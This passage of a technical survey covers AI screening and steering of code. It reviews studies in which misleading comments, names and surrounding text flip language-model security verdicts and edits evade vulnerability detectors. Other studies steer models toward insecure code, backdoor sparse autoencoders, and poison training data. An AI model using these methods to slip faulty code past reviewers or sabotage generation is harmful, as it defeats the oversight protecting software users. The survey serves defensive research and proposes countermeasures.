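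In preliminary runs on weaknesses found mostly in C and C++, the probe did no better than chance. Wiryadi could not say whether the language, the small sample or the type of weakness was responsible. The probe is intended for reviewing code that agents write, but it has been tested only on code from existing software projects.

### How well models judge unaltered code

Most research on code that deceives a reviewer concerns other kinds of screen. Some studies test judges, which are language models asked for a verdict on code. Others test detectors, which are models trained on labelled code to recognise vulnerabilities. Judges and detectors both make mistakes even when nobody tries to mislead them.

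Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge the correctness of 2,686 Java and Python functions. The models saw each function and a description of its task, but no tests or reference solution. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, still accepted half of the wrong functions as correct.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware modules written in Verilog, a circuit design language. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2 to 59%. At these rates, all but one would miss at most 4 of the 100 faults in the example, but the models would raise between 18 and 531 false alarms.

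If these results hold for ordinary software, the best judges are now far more accurate than any probe described so far. A probe could still save money by selecting which code such a judge checks, but the judge would then never check faulty code that the probe had missed.

### Names and comments that change a verdict

An edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged should not affect a judgement of whether the program is correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for six models, using 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect program that people had submitted, removed all comments and then made one of six superficial changes. The models reasoned step by step before judging the programs.

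The table shows how often three of the judges recognised the incorrect Python programs.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Comment stating that the code is correct | 51.0% | 51.8% | 65.3% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 60.8% | 60.2% | 81.3% |
| Random variable names | 55.4% | 51.8% | 69.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 82.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |

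A statement that the code was correct led each judge to accept at least 11 percentage points more of the incorrect programs. Random names had nearly the same effect, although they make code harder to read. Comments about the wrong task made the judges stricter in general. With these comments, GPT-4o recognised only 60.5% of the correct Python programs, down from 84.7%. An attacker could use either of the first two changes to get faulty code accepted, or add comments about the wrong task to get good code rejected.

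Adding an unused function at the start of a Python program made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini more lenient. An attacker who doesn't know which judge is in use therefore can't be sure that a change will help.

To counter the biases, Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before giving its verdict, but the biases remained. The judge did not run the tests, so it had to work out the results itself. Removing comments before judging, as discussed for output prediction, would not help against unusual names.

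### Edits that hide vulnerabilities from trained detectors

Attacks on trained detectors often work by trial and error. The attacker edits a vulnerable function and tries another edit if the detector still flags it. In *AdvCodeGen* (2026), Jung, Li and colleagues had a language model make the edits, following 19 rules for changing names, operators, loops and conditions. They tested six detectors with 60 million to 3 billion parameters on two collections of C and C++ functions.

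The highest success rate was 81.5% on the BigVul collection and 60.3% on the Devign collection. Earlier methods, which mostly rename variables or add unused code, typically stayed below 40%. Changing conditions and loops and nesting the code more deeply were most effective. In the example with 1,000 functions, a success rate of 81.5% would cut detected faults from 80 to about 15.

Two details weaken these results. Some edits may have changed what the code did, since about 97% of the edited programs compiled but only about 92% passed their unit tests. Some of the detectors also performed poorly on unedited code. Their accuracy on Devign was only 53 to 64%, and the detector with the highest evasion rate on BigVul missed 36% of the vulnerable functions there.

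*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) combined renaming with changes to the code's structure. Its search used the detector's confidence to guide each new attempt, and switched between the two kinds of edit when one stopped helping. Against three small detectors, its success rate was on average 26.05% higher than earlier methods'.

Both attacks need repeated access to the detector's output. A team can make this harder by limiting the number of submissions and hiding the score from contributors, although an attacker might practise on a similar detector instead. Neither study shows how well these measures would work.

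Hort et al. instead edited each function in several ways that preserved its behaviour, then combined the detector's predictions for the edited copies. They tried 16 kinds of edit, two detectors and three ways of combining the predictions, and none of the combinations raised accuracy on Devign. However, they used ordinary functions, not ones altered to evade detection. The method might still help against evasion, because an attacker's edit may work only in one exact form, and further edits could then undo its effect.

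### Functions that look familiar

Models also make mistakes when code closely resembles something they have often seen. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, studied common functions with one small change that alters the result. For example, models tend to assume that a standard-looking vowel test accepts all five vowels even when one is missing from its list.

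The researchers added such functions to 50 short Python programs without changing what the programs do, then had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the output. Average accuracy was 89.1% on the original programs, 86.3% with the familiar functions added in their normal form, and 16.7% with the changed versions. The models therefore failed because they overlooked the change, not because the added code was too complex.

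GPT-4o helped create the ten functions in this test, but they also misled the other two models. Translations of the functions into C, Rust and Go reduced average accuracy to between 19 and 25%. Replacing all the names in the code with random text raised average accuracy only from 11.7 to 18.9%, so the models were responding mainly to its structure.

The ten functions are atypical because the researchers chose ones that misled GPT-4o. Fewer than one in ten attempts to create such a function succeeded. The models also had to predict an output rather than find a fault, though a reviewer who misunderstands what a program does is likely to misjudge it too.

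Average accuracy stayed at 16.7% even when Bernstein and colleagues explained the problem in the prompt, gave an example and told the models to check the logic carefully. Models with built-in reasoning did much better and recognised most of the changed functions. A few still fooled them, including one that reduced the average accuracy of o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 13%.

Running the program would reveal its real output. The researchers discuss this remedy but did not test it, and they note that it needs suitable inputs and a safe place to run unknown code. A team that intends to use the code can usually meet these requirements, since it has to test the code at some point anyway.

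### Text around the code that changes a security verdict

Automated reviewers often receive other text along with the code, such as the author's name, a description of the change and the results of earlier checks. A contributor can write much of this text. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied only the text accompanying the code. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on vulnerable functions in C, C++, Java and Python.

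The experiment compared a reassuring version of each kind of text with an alarming one. The wording of the task had the largest effect, changing the share of vulnerabilities the models found by a relative average of 33.2%. The result of an earlier check changed it by 23.5%, and information about the author by 18.4%. Not every model reacted in the expected direction. GPT-5.2, for example, found more vulnerabilities in code attributed to a senior security engineer.

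The C and C++ test also included the fixed version of each vulnerable function, which showed that alarming text did not make the models more accurate. When a model found more vulnerabilities, it also raised more false alarms, and the two rates rose by almost exactly the same amount. The text only made the models more or less likely to call code vulnerable. In nine cases, new text led GPT-5.2 to flag a vulnerability it had missed, but it named the real problem in only two of them.

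Only about half of the flagged functions were vulnerable, which is what random flagging would achieve in a set where half the functions are vulnerable. This is much worse than the result for hardware modules, perhaps partly because a vulnerable function and its fixed version can be almost identical, and because some vulnerabilities depend on code elsewhere in the project.

The surrounding text affected detection more for vulnerabilities that require following the program's logic than for those with a recognisable pattern. Information about the author changed the detection rate by 17.0 percentage points for the first group and 8.6 points for the second. Sabotage that is hard to see in the code is therefore also easier to hide with reassuring text.

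Shahriar and colleagues then simulated an attack on an automated review system. They added a false author, a reassuring description and invented check results to functions that each model had correctly classified as vulnerable. The table shows how many of these verdicts changed to "safe", and what happened when the system's instructions warned the model about such text.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Detailed warning |
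|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97.2% | 87.0% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA 4 | 92.9% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7% | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7% | 64.3% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 27.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 20.9% | 24.6% |

The detailed warning worked well for Gemini and GPT-5.2, but it made Claude more likely to change its verdict. Against open models, which a team would need to read hidden states, the attack still succeeded in 39 to 88% of cases.

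The comparison does not test whether honest information about the author or the change would also have altered some verdicts, because the original prompts contained no such information. A simple remedy is to ask for the security verdict before showing the model the extra text. This would keep the original detections, since the models had correctly flagged every one of these functions without that text. The system would still be exposed to misleading comments inside the code.

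### Whether hidden states avoid these failures

None of these studies measured how the altered code affected scores computed from hidden states, so it is unknown whether a probe would have caught the programs that misled judges and detectors. There are reasons to expect it would have caught some and missed others.

Text around the code, such as the author's name and the description, is the easiest to deal with. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so if the code comes first, the text that follows can't change the hidden states of the code's tokens. A probe that reads only those tokens would give the same score with or without that text, but the text could still change the score from a probe that reads the last token of the whole prompt.

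Comments and names inside the program change the hidden states of later tokens, so a probe could have these biases too. A team could remove comments and standardise names before scoring. It would have to do the same to its contrast pairs, or the direction would come from a different kind of text than the code being scored. No one has tested whether enough of the signal survives this cleaning.

Screening familiar-looking functions depends largely on whether the model's hidden states reflect the small change, and some evidence suggests that they may. As described earlier, directions usually separated correct programs from copies with a single fault, and Chen, Guo and colleagues found hidden states that contained the right output even though the model's answer was wrong. But models had already missed the changes in Bernstein and colleagues' functions, so the hidden states may contain less information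 about these changes than about ordinary faults.

A probe can also have its own weaknesses. *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that probes for detecting malicious prompts did poorly on new kinds of data because they had learned trigger words and typical instruction patterns. Simple methods based on short word sequences performed about as well. A code probe could similarly learn to associate certain function calls with vulnerable code. An attacker could then evade the probe by avoiding those calls, even if the same edit would not mislead a judge.

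Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues leave open whether their correctness signal reflects an understanding of a program's logic or patterns that tend to accompany correct code. Testing altered programs would help to answer this, and to show whether faulty code can be edited to pass the screen. A team could take faulty programs that score below its threshold, apply behaviour-preserving edits and rerun the tests to confirm that the fault is still there. It could then count how many of the edited programs score above the threshold, and how many change the same model's written verdict. Applying the same edits to correct programs would show whether they raise the scores of all code.

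Llama-3.1-8B would be a convenient model for this experiment, since Moon and colleagues tested it as a judge and Wiryadi used it for a probe. The experiment would cover edits by an attacker who doesn't know about the probe. An attacker with a copy of the model and the probe could also search for edits that raise the probe's score, much as the attacks on trained detectors do.

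## Steering code generation toward or away from correct code

Screening deals with code that already exists. A team that can change a model's hidden states can also intervene earlier, by steering the model as it writes. The later layers continue from the altered hidden state, and the model may choose different tokens. In its simplest form, steering replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h* + *α* *v*,

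where *v* is a direction and *α* is a number that sets the strength. A positive *α* moves the hidden state toward what *v* represents, and a negative one moves it away.

In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, the direction from incorrect to correct code was (1, 0), and one incorrect program had the state (0, 2). Steering with a strength of 2 changes this state to (2, 2), the state of the correct program for the same task. A probe would now classify this state as correct code. But the model will write correct code only if its later layers use this direction, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether they do.

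### Choosing the vector, the place and the strength

The steering vector is usually the difference between the model's mean activations on two groups of programs. Another option is the weights of a trained probe, which point in the direction that raises the probe's score fastest. In Yan and Yao's work on security, the mean difference gave better results than the probe weights in eight of nine comparisons.

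A team can steer the hidden state after one layer or the output of individual attention heads before the model adds it to the hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads to choose from, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The team also has to decide whether to steer the prompt's tokens or only the ones the model writes.

The same steering strength can have different effects because vectors differ in length and hidden states differ in how much they vary. Some researchers therefore measure strength in units of the hidden states' variation. Steering too weakly changes nothing, while steering too strongly breaks the code, since a single wrong token can make a program invalid. Wendlinger and colleagues tried several strengths of a security vector on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of programs that worked and were secure was 49.3% without steering, 52.9% at a strength of 1 and 48.4% at a strength of 3. Security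 among the programs that compiled was highest at 3, so measuring only security would have led to too strong a setting.

### SVEN, an early method for both purposes

SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) predates most work on steering code models. It trains a prefix, a short series of vectors placed before the input as if they were tokens, without changing the model's weights or directly editing the hidden states of the user's text. The same training method can produce a prefix for secure code or one for insecure code, so the design supported both defense and attack from the start.

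*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) found that SVEN did poorly on newer models. Without a prefix, 76.8% of the programs by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed a security scanner. SVEN's insecure prefix lowered this to 54.0%, but its secure prefix also lowered it, to 65.0%. The 14B model showed the same pattern. Training failed altogether on the 3B model, which suggests the method needed adjustments that the researchers did not make. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well SVEN can work.

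### Correctness directions from sparse autoencoders

A single number in a hidden state usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. PtTrust's autoencoder compresses hidden states, but a sparse one expands them. The version that Tahimic and Cheng used for Gemma-2 2B has about eight times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. It approximates the hidden state as

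*h* ≈ *b* + *a*(1) *d*(1) + *a*(2) *d*(2) + …,

where *b* is a constant vector, *a*(*i*) is the activity of feature *i* and *d*(*i*) is that feature's direction. Activities below a learned threshold become zero. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty for each active feature. Each *d*(*i*) is then a candidate for steering.

Tahimic and Cheng had the model solve tasks from MBPP and recorded the features active at the last token of each prompt. They ignored features that were active in more than 2% of ordinary text. For the rest, they calculated

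separation = share of solved tasks with the feature active − share of failed tasks with the feature active.

The best feature for correct code, in layer 16, had a separation of 0.221. For example, if it were active for 40% of the solved tasks, it would be active for about 18% of the failed ones. The model had not yet written any code when the feature was measured, so the feature may partly reflect how easy the task is, and adding it to the hidden state would not make a hard task easier.

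Steering with this feature repaired about 4% of incorrect programs and broke about 15% of correct ones. These rates match 11 of 272 incorrect programs and 17 of 116 correct ones, which would mean the number of solved tasks fell from 116 to 110. One repaired program was supposed to count how often each character appears in a text. The original returned zero for every character, while the steered version contained a loop that counted them.

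The researchers chose the steering strength that repaired the most programs, without a penalty for breaking others, which may explain part of the damage. The repairs are also weak evidence for a correctness direction, because almost any disturbance will turn a few failures into successes. In a separate experiment described below, removing an unrelated feature repaired 5.5% of the incorrect programs, more than steering did.

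Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when a second feature predicts an error. This would hardly help with the feature they found, because it flags almost every program. At its reported rates, it would flag about 113 of the 116 correct programs, so steering would still put nearly all of them at risk.

When the researchers steered toward incorrect code, the model repeated the digit 8 because the feature that best distinguished failed tasks promotes variants of the word "eight". They used almost ten times the strength they had used for correct code. They searched for a setting that would produce code that looked similar but no longer worked, and found none, so the experiment gives an attacker no way to produce subtle faults.

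### Removing a direction from the weights

Steering adds a direction temporarily, but a team with the weights can also remove one for good. For a direction *d* of length 1, removal replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*,

which leaves no component along *d*. Tahimic and Cheng made the same change to every weight matrix that writes into the hidden state, so that the model could no longer produce the direction at all.

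Removing the feature associated with correct code broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Afterward, the model often wrote only comments or nothing. This shows that the model uses the feature, but probably for writing code in general, since the feature also promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks, which both correct and incorrect programs need. Removing the feature associated with incorrect code repaired only 2.2% of failures, fewer than removing the unrelated feature did.

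An attacker could use the same operation to sabotage a model before passing it on, but the empty answers would make the sabotage easy to notice.

### How DuoSteer chooses where to steer

DuoSteer, which Yan and Yao published in August 2026, gives much better results with two vectors, one for safety and one for correctness. They first had Llama-3.1-8B write ten programs for each prompt, checked them with the scanner CodeQL, and paired safe programs with vulnerable ones for the same prompt. This gave 4,260 contrast pairs covering five types of weakness in Python. Because the same model wrote both programs in a pair, the directions can't reflect differences in who wrote the code, which is a concern with many of the pairs used for correctness.

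The researchers created another 5,082 pairs by explicitly asking for vulnerable code. They used these only to test attention heads, since a vector built from them might have represented the request for insecure code.

To find the heads that influence security, they switched off one head at a time, as described at the start, by setting its output to zero. For each pair, they measured how this changed the

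margin = average log-probability per token of the safe program − the same average for the vulnerable program.

Suppose the averages are −0.50 and −0.60, giving a margin of 0.10. If switching off a head reduces the margin to 0.04, that head was helping to make the safe program more probable.

Probe accuracy was almost no guide to which heads mattered, although training a probe on each head and steering the heads with the most accurate probes is a simpler approach. For every weakness, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of switching a head off was between -0.072 and 0.072, where 1 would be a perfect match. The most influential heads ranked between about 65th and 250th for probe accuracy. These correlations are for safety probes, so they don't show that the same holds for correctness. Yan and Yao also tested only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, so they may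 have missed a relationship, or important heads, among the other 768.

The choice of heads made a large difference for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker's script run in another user's browser. Steering the influential heads with the safety vector reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering the heads chosen by probe accuracy reduced it only to 52.9%. But steering the influential heads also reduced correctness more. Yan and Yao combine correctness and safety into one score by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. Averaged over the five weaknesses, this score is 32.3% without steering and 42.2% with the safety vector, whichever way they chose the heads, so finding the influential heads did not by itself improve the overall trade-off. Steering a whole layer gives 43.6%.

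### Adding a correctness vector

The second vector is meant to restore correctness, which safety steering reduces. Yan and Yao built it from about 400 pairs of programs for each weakness. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect program, and CodeQL classified both as safe, so safety was the same within each pair. They ranked the heads again, this time by their effect on correctness, then added each vector at its own set of heads with its own strength. Where the sets overlapped, they added both vectors.

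The test covered 274 tasks from SecCodePLT, a security benchmark. CodeQL checked the code for vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 judged correctness, agreeing with a human reviewer on 467 of 500 programs. The table shows percentages without steering, with the safety vector applied at the influential heads, and with DuoSteer.

| Weakness | Vulnerable, unsteered | Vulnerable, safety vector | Vulnerable, DuoSteer | Correct, unsteered | Correct, safety vector | Correct, DuoSteer |
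|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 | 33.3 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 27.5 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 54.9 | 94.1 |

Yan and Yao report that vulnerabilities fell by an average of 26.9 percentage points and correctness rose by 7.5, although the vulnerability changes in their table average 26.1. Unsafe deserialisation accounts for much of both changes. Without it, vulnerabilities fell by an average of 16.5 points and correctness rose by only 0.6.

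The cross-site scripting results show why a team should look at both security and correctness. DuoSteer reduced the number of vulnerable programs from 28 to 2 out of 51, but the number of correct ones also fell, from 46 to 42. Developers mainly need programs that are both correct and safe. Steering raised the number of these from 18–23 to 40–42, where the exact counts depend on how many programs were both incorrect and vulnerable. Steering was clearly worthwhile here, but not for path traversal, where vulnerabilities barely changed and correctness fell by 11.5 points.

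The researchers picked the settings that did best on the test tasks, which usually exaggerates a result. When they picked settings on separate pairs instead, DuoSteer's average combined score fell only from 57.9% to 55.0%. How the model chose tokens mattered more. In the main results, it always chose the most probable token. When it chose tokens with some randomness, DuoSteer still improved the combined score for all five weaknesses, but the score for unsafe deserialisation fell from 94.1% to 39.6%.

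Unit-test results, available for three weaknesses, showed the same pattern as the GPT-4.1 results. The share of tasks that passed every test rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for unsafe deserialisation and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection, but fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DuoSteer also improved the combined score for every weakness, although most gains were small enough to be due to chance.

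This is much better evidence for steering toward correctness than the sparse-autoencoder result. Adding the correctness vector raised correctness for four of the five weaknesses compared with using the safety vector alone. Yan and Yao built the vector from finished programs for similar tasks, while Tahimic and Cheng chose a feature before the model had written anything. But Yan and Yao did not test the correctness vector without safety steering, so its effect on its own is unknown. They also needed separate pairs and settings for each weakness.

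A team without access to hidden states can list common security mistakes in the prompt. For cross-site scripting, this reduced the vulnerability rate to 15.7% and kept correctness at 86.3%, for a combined score not far below DuoSteer's. For unsafe deserialisation, it reduced the vulnerability rate to 11.8%, but only 15.7% of the programs were correct. Retraining the model on safe and correct programs did worse overall and made cross-site scripting more common. A team should try the prompt first and measure both security and correctness before building steering vectors.

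### Steering only when a probe gives a warning

A steering vector applied at every token also changes code that was already fine. Yu and colleagues reduce this problem with Mixture of Linear Corrections, which trains a probe and a vector for each of nine weakness types. At each token, the method adds only the vectors whose probes detect a risk. It also reduces the steering strength exponentially as the program gets longer, because the model generates each token from its earlier steered output and the effect builds up.

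The table shows what each restriction contributed for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, with vectors taken from the probes' weights. Security is the share of programs that passed CodeQL, and function is the share of HumanEval tasks solved.

| Setting | Security | Function |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Both restrictions | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Steering at every token | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| No reduction over time | 85.8% | 69.6% |

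Without the reduction over time, security was slightly higher but the model solved far fewer tasks. Another version, in which a small neural network calculates the vector from the current hidden state, reached 85.7% for security and 81.2% for function. The headline gains of 8.9 points in security and 2.1 points in function come from these two versions, so no single version achieved both.

The method raised security only slightly for the other two models, from 83.8% to at most 85.0% for the 3B model and from 87.8% to at most 88.5% for the 14B model. Yu and colleagues also measured security and function on different tasks, so the results don't show how many programs were both secure and functional. This matters because code that does nothing can pass a security scan.

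Vectors from one model sometimes affected a closely related model. Yu and colleagues applied vectors from Qwen2.5-Coder to the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models of the same size and structure. Security rose by 2.7 points for the 3B model and 0.3 points for the 7B model, but fell by 5.4 points for the 14B model, so a defensive vector can reduce security in a model it hasn't been tested on.

### One security direction for many weaknesses

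Building a separate vector for each weakness takes work and may leave some weaknesses uncovered. SCS-Code, the steering method of Wendlinger and colleagues, uses a single security vector for each model. To build it, they showed the model a secure and a vulnerable program, labelled A and B, and asked which it would choose. They appended each answer in turn and took the difference between the two hidden states at the answer token. Alternating which program was labelled A kept the vector from representing the letter. Using more than about 50 pairs hardly changed the vector.

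The researchers picked the layer at which adding the vector changed the most choices, usually layer 12 or 13, and steered both the prompt and the generated code. A vector built only from Python pairs also helped in other languages. On CWEval, which covers five languages, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 13.6% to 16.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 20.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. These gains are modest, and about four in five programs still failed a functional or security test.

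On another benchmark, CodeGuard+, random vectors of the same length slightly lowered Llama-3.1-8B's results, so the improvement depends on the vector's direction. Forcing the model to use certain safe expressions worked better than steering (59.2% compared with 52.9%), and combining the two worked best (61.6%).

Cryptographic code offers a cleaner test, because a single choice often decides whether a program is secure. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) created 48,000 pairs of programs that differ in one such choice, such as whether an encryption key is random or fixed. The pairs cover ten kinds of mistake in four languages.

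The difference between secure and insecure hidden states was up to 22 times as long for some kinds of mistake as for others, so a simple average would mostly reflect the few kinds with the largest differences. Lu and colleagues therefore scaled every difference to length one. They then ran principal component analysis without centring the differences, which avoids the loss of signal described earlier, and chose the component that pointed toward secure code for the most kinds of mistake.

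This vector raised the share of programs that used the secure option by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across five models. It still helped when the researchers built it without examples of the language or the kind of mistake they were testing, with gains of 4.5 to 13.4 points. A defender may therefore not need examples of every weakness in advance, at least within cryptography.

Lu and colleagues also rebuilt the SCS-Code vector from their pairs, and it produced fewer secure choices than their own vector in all five models. But for Llama, SCS-Code produced more programs that were both secure and valid. "Valid" means that the code parses or compiles and makes the required cryptographic calls, so these results don't show whether the programs passed functional tests. The comparison used the same layer and strength for both methods, which may not suit SCS-Code.

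### Reversing the sign

A vector that steers a model toward secure code can also be used to steer it toward insecure code. Yan and Yao point this out for DuoSteer but did not test it, whereas the two studies that use a single security direction did.

Wendlinger and colleagues first tested reversing the steering vector on the choice between programs A and B. Subtracting the vector changed more answers than adding it, and they conclude that steering a model toward vulnerable code is easier than steering it toward secure code. Their results for generated code on CodeGuard+ are less clear.

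| Model | Working and secure, steered toward secure | Working and secure, unsteered | Working and secure, reversed | Working, unsteered | Working, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34.9% | 33.0% | 31.6% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.9% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Mistral | 48.7% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 60.3% | 52.8% | 47.3% | 80.3% | 80.6% |
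| CodeLlama | 48.2% | 42.1% | 42.9% | 68.1% | 66.2% |
| StarCoder2 | 46.4% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 75.6% |

The reversed vector had the larger effect only for Mistral and StarCoder2. For Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama, it slightly raised the share of working and secure programs. The last two columns matter more to a defender. Reversal changed the share of working programs by at most 2.6 points, so a team that ran only functional tests would not notice the reversal. For StarCoder2, more programs worked after reversal, but fewer were secure.

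A likely reason is that the security direction is only weakly related to correctness. Wendlinger and colleagues also built a correctness direction from programs with small inserted faults. Its cosine with the security direction was between 0.02 and 0.44 in five models, so moving along one changes the other only partly. They used the correctness direction only for this comparison and did not steer with it.

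Reversal had a stronger and more consistent effect on cryptographic code. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the rates Lu and colleagues report for valid programs and for programs both valid and secure.

| Model | Secure, steered toward secure | Secure, unsteered | Secure, reversed | Valid but insecure, unsteered | Valid but insecure, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 77.1% | 62.1% | 33.2% | 25.2% | 35.6% |
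| CodeGemma | 56.7% | 46.3% | 28.6% | 16.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 56.2% | 36.2% | 29.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 69.5% | 64.2% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.7% | 61.9% | 50.8% | 33.3% | 42.3% |

In all five models, the reversed vector lowered security by more than the original raised it, with losses of 11 to 29 points. Four of the models made the secure choice more than half the time before steering, so they had more room to fall than to rise, but this doesn't fully explain the difference because CodeGemma, which started at 46.3%, showed it too. Valid but insecure programs rose by only 6 to 12 points because some of the steered code was also broken.

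Yu and colleagues had less success when they tried to weaken security. The most effective of their vectors lowered it by 5.3 points, and some raised it. They had added the reversed vectors for all nine weaknesses at once and suspect that these partly cancelled each other out.

Researchers have therefore demonstrated steering toward insecure code, with effects ranging from negligible to large, but not steering toward subtly incorrect code. To guard against both, the team should run security tests as well as functional ones on the code that the complete system produces, and repeat them after any change to a steering vector or its strength.

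### Tampered vectors and autoencoders

An attacker who controls the running model, for example by breaking into a server, gains little from reversed steering, because they could retrain or replace the model instead, probably with a stronger effect. One possible advantage of steering is that changing the vector leaves the model's weights intact, so the attack would pass a check of the model file.

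The objection is weaker when a team installs the harmful component itself. Teams already download sparse autoencoders trained by other people, and they could download steering vectors too. An attacker who publishes a harmful file of either kind needs no access to the team's system, just as Mithril Security needed no access to users' systems to distribute its poisoned model.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). When a team steers with a sparse autoencoder, the autoencoder's reconstruction can replace the hidden state, so whoever trained the autoencoder can influence everything the later layers receive. The researchers changed only the decoder, which turns features back into a hidden state. They left the language model and the encoder, which calculates the features, unchanged.

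The altered autoencoders made three open models insert an unrequested line into the programs they wrote. One version did this whenever it was in use, while in another the insertion depended on a cue in the prompt, like the backdoors that attackers plant through training data. The line only printed a harmless greeting, so the experiment shows that a tampered autoencoder can add code of the attacker's choice, but not that it can introduce a vulnerability that reviewers would miss. The attack's success varied between models and layers.

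Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the change. The altered autoencoder has the same encoder as the original, so it produces exactly the same active features for a given hidden state, and a team that inspects only those features would have no reason to suspect a change. Ahlers and colleagues also found that the alteration could strongly affect the model's output while causing only fairly small changes in several standard measures of autoencoder quality.

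Nobody has reported the same attack with a downloaded correctness or security vector, but it would be simpler because reversing the vector's sign takes no training. The harm might also extend beyond code. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues found that vectors obtained by fine-tuning a model on insecure code made the original model give more harmful answers in unrelated areas.

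The team can easily detect a simple reversal by running a few secure and vulnerable programs through the model and checking that the secure ones score higher along the vector. This won't detect an altered decoder, or a vector that mixes the expected direction with a harmful one. Building vectors from the team's own tested pairs is safer, and takes little work if about 50 pairs are enough. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing, so a team will usually have to download one. It can compare the file with the publisher's original, then run the same coding tasks with and without the autoencoder and compare the resulting code. The coding tasks could still miss a change that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue.

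## Finding poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker can influence a code model by publishing poisoned examples that a developer later collects as training data. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally on most inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them.

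### What poisoned models have done in experiments

In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned Python completion models to suggest insecure code to one chosen group of developers. The trigger was something the group's files already contained, so the attacker did not need to modify them. The simplest earlier attacks included the full insecure code in the poisoned examples, where a scanner could find it. The earlier TrojanPuzzle attack kept the complete insecure code out of the training data, but it worked only for some combinations of trigger and flaw. The 2024 attacks removed that restriction. Of the defences the researchers tried, only fine-pruning gave more than a little protection. It removes parts of the network that clean inputs rarely use and then retrains the rest.

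Other attacks make a model misjudge code. For example, a poisoned summariser can describe unsafe code as harmless, and a reviewer who relies on the summary may accept the code. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) reports that such an attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, or about 0.007%. Most studies of defences use 1 to 10%.

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in models that write Verilog, a hardware design language. The planted code copies a circuit's input into a hidden register and changes nothing else, so the circuit passes every functional test. Nobody can patch the flaw once the chip is built.

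Poisoning the original training data of a large commercial model is difficult for outsiders. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) describes a shift toward attacks made later, when someone adapts a finished model, for instance by writing its standing instructions. Cleaning the training data does not prevent these attacks.

### Finding poisoned examples from their hidden states

The most common method for using hidden states to find poisoned examples is the spectral signature, which researchers first developed for images. It relies on poisoned examples sharing a trait that sets them apart from the rest.

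The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every example through it and stores one vector of hidden-state values per example. The next step is to subtract the average vector *m* and find the direction *v* along which the results vary most. This is the principal component analysis that Ribeiro and colleagues applied to contrast pairs, except that the defender has no labels. Each example with hidden state *h* then receives

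outlier score = ((*h* − *m*) · *v*)²,

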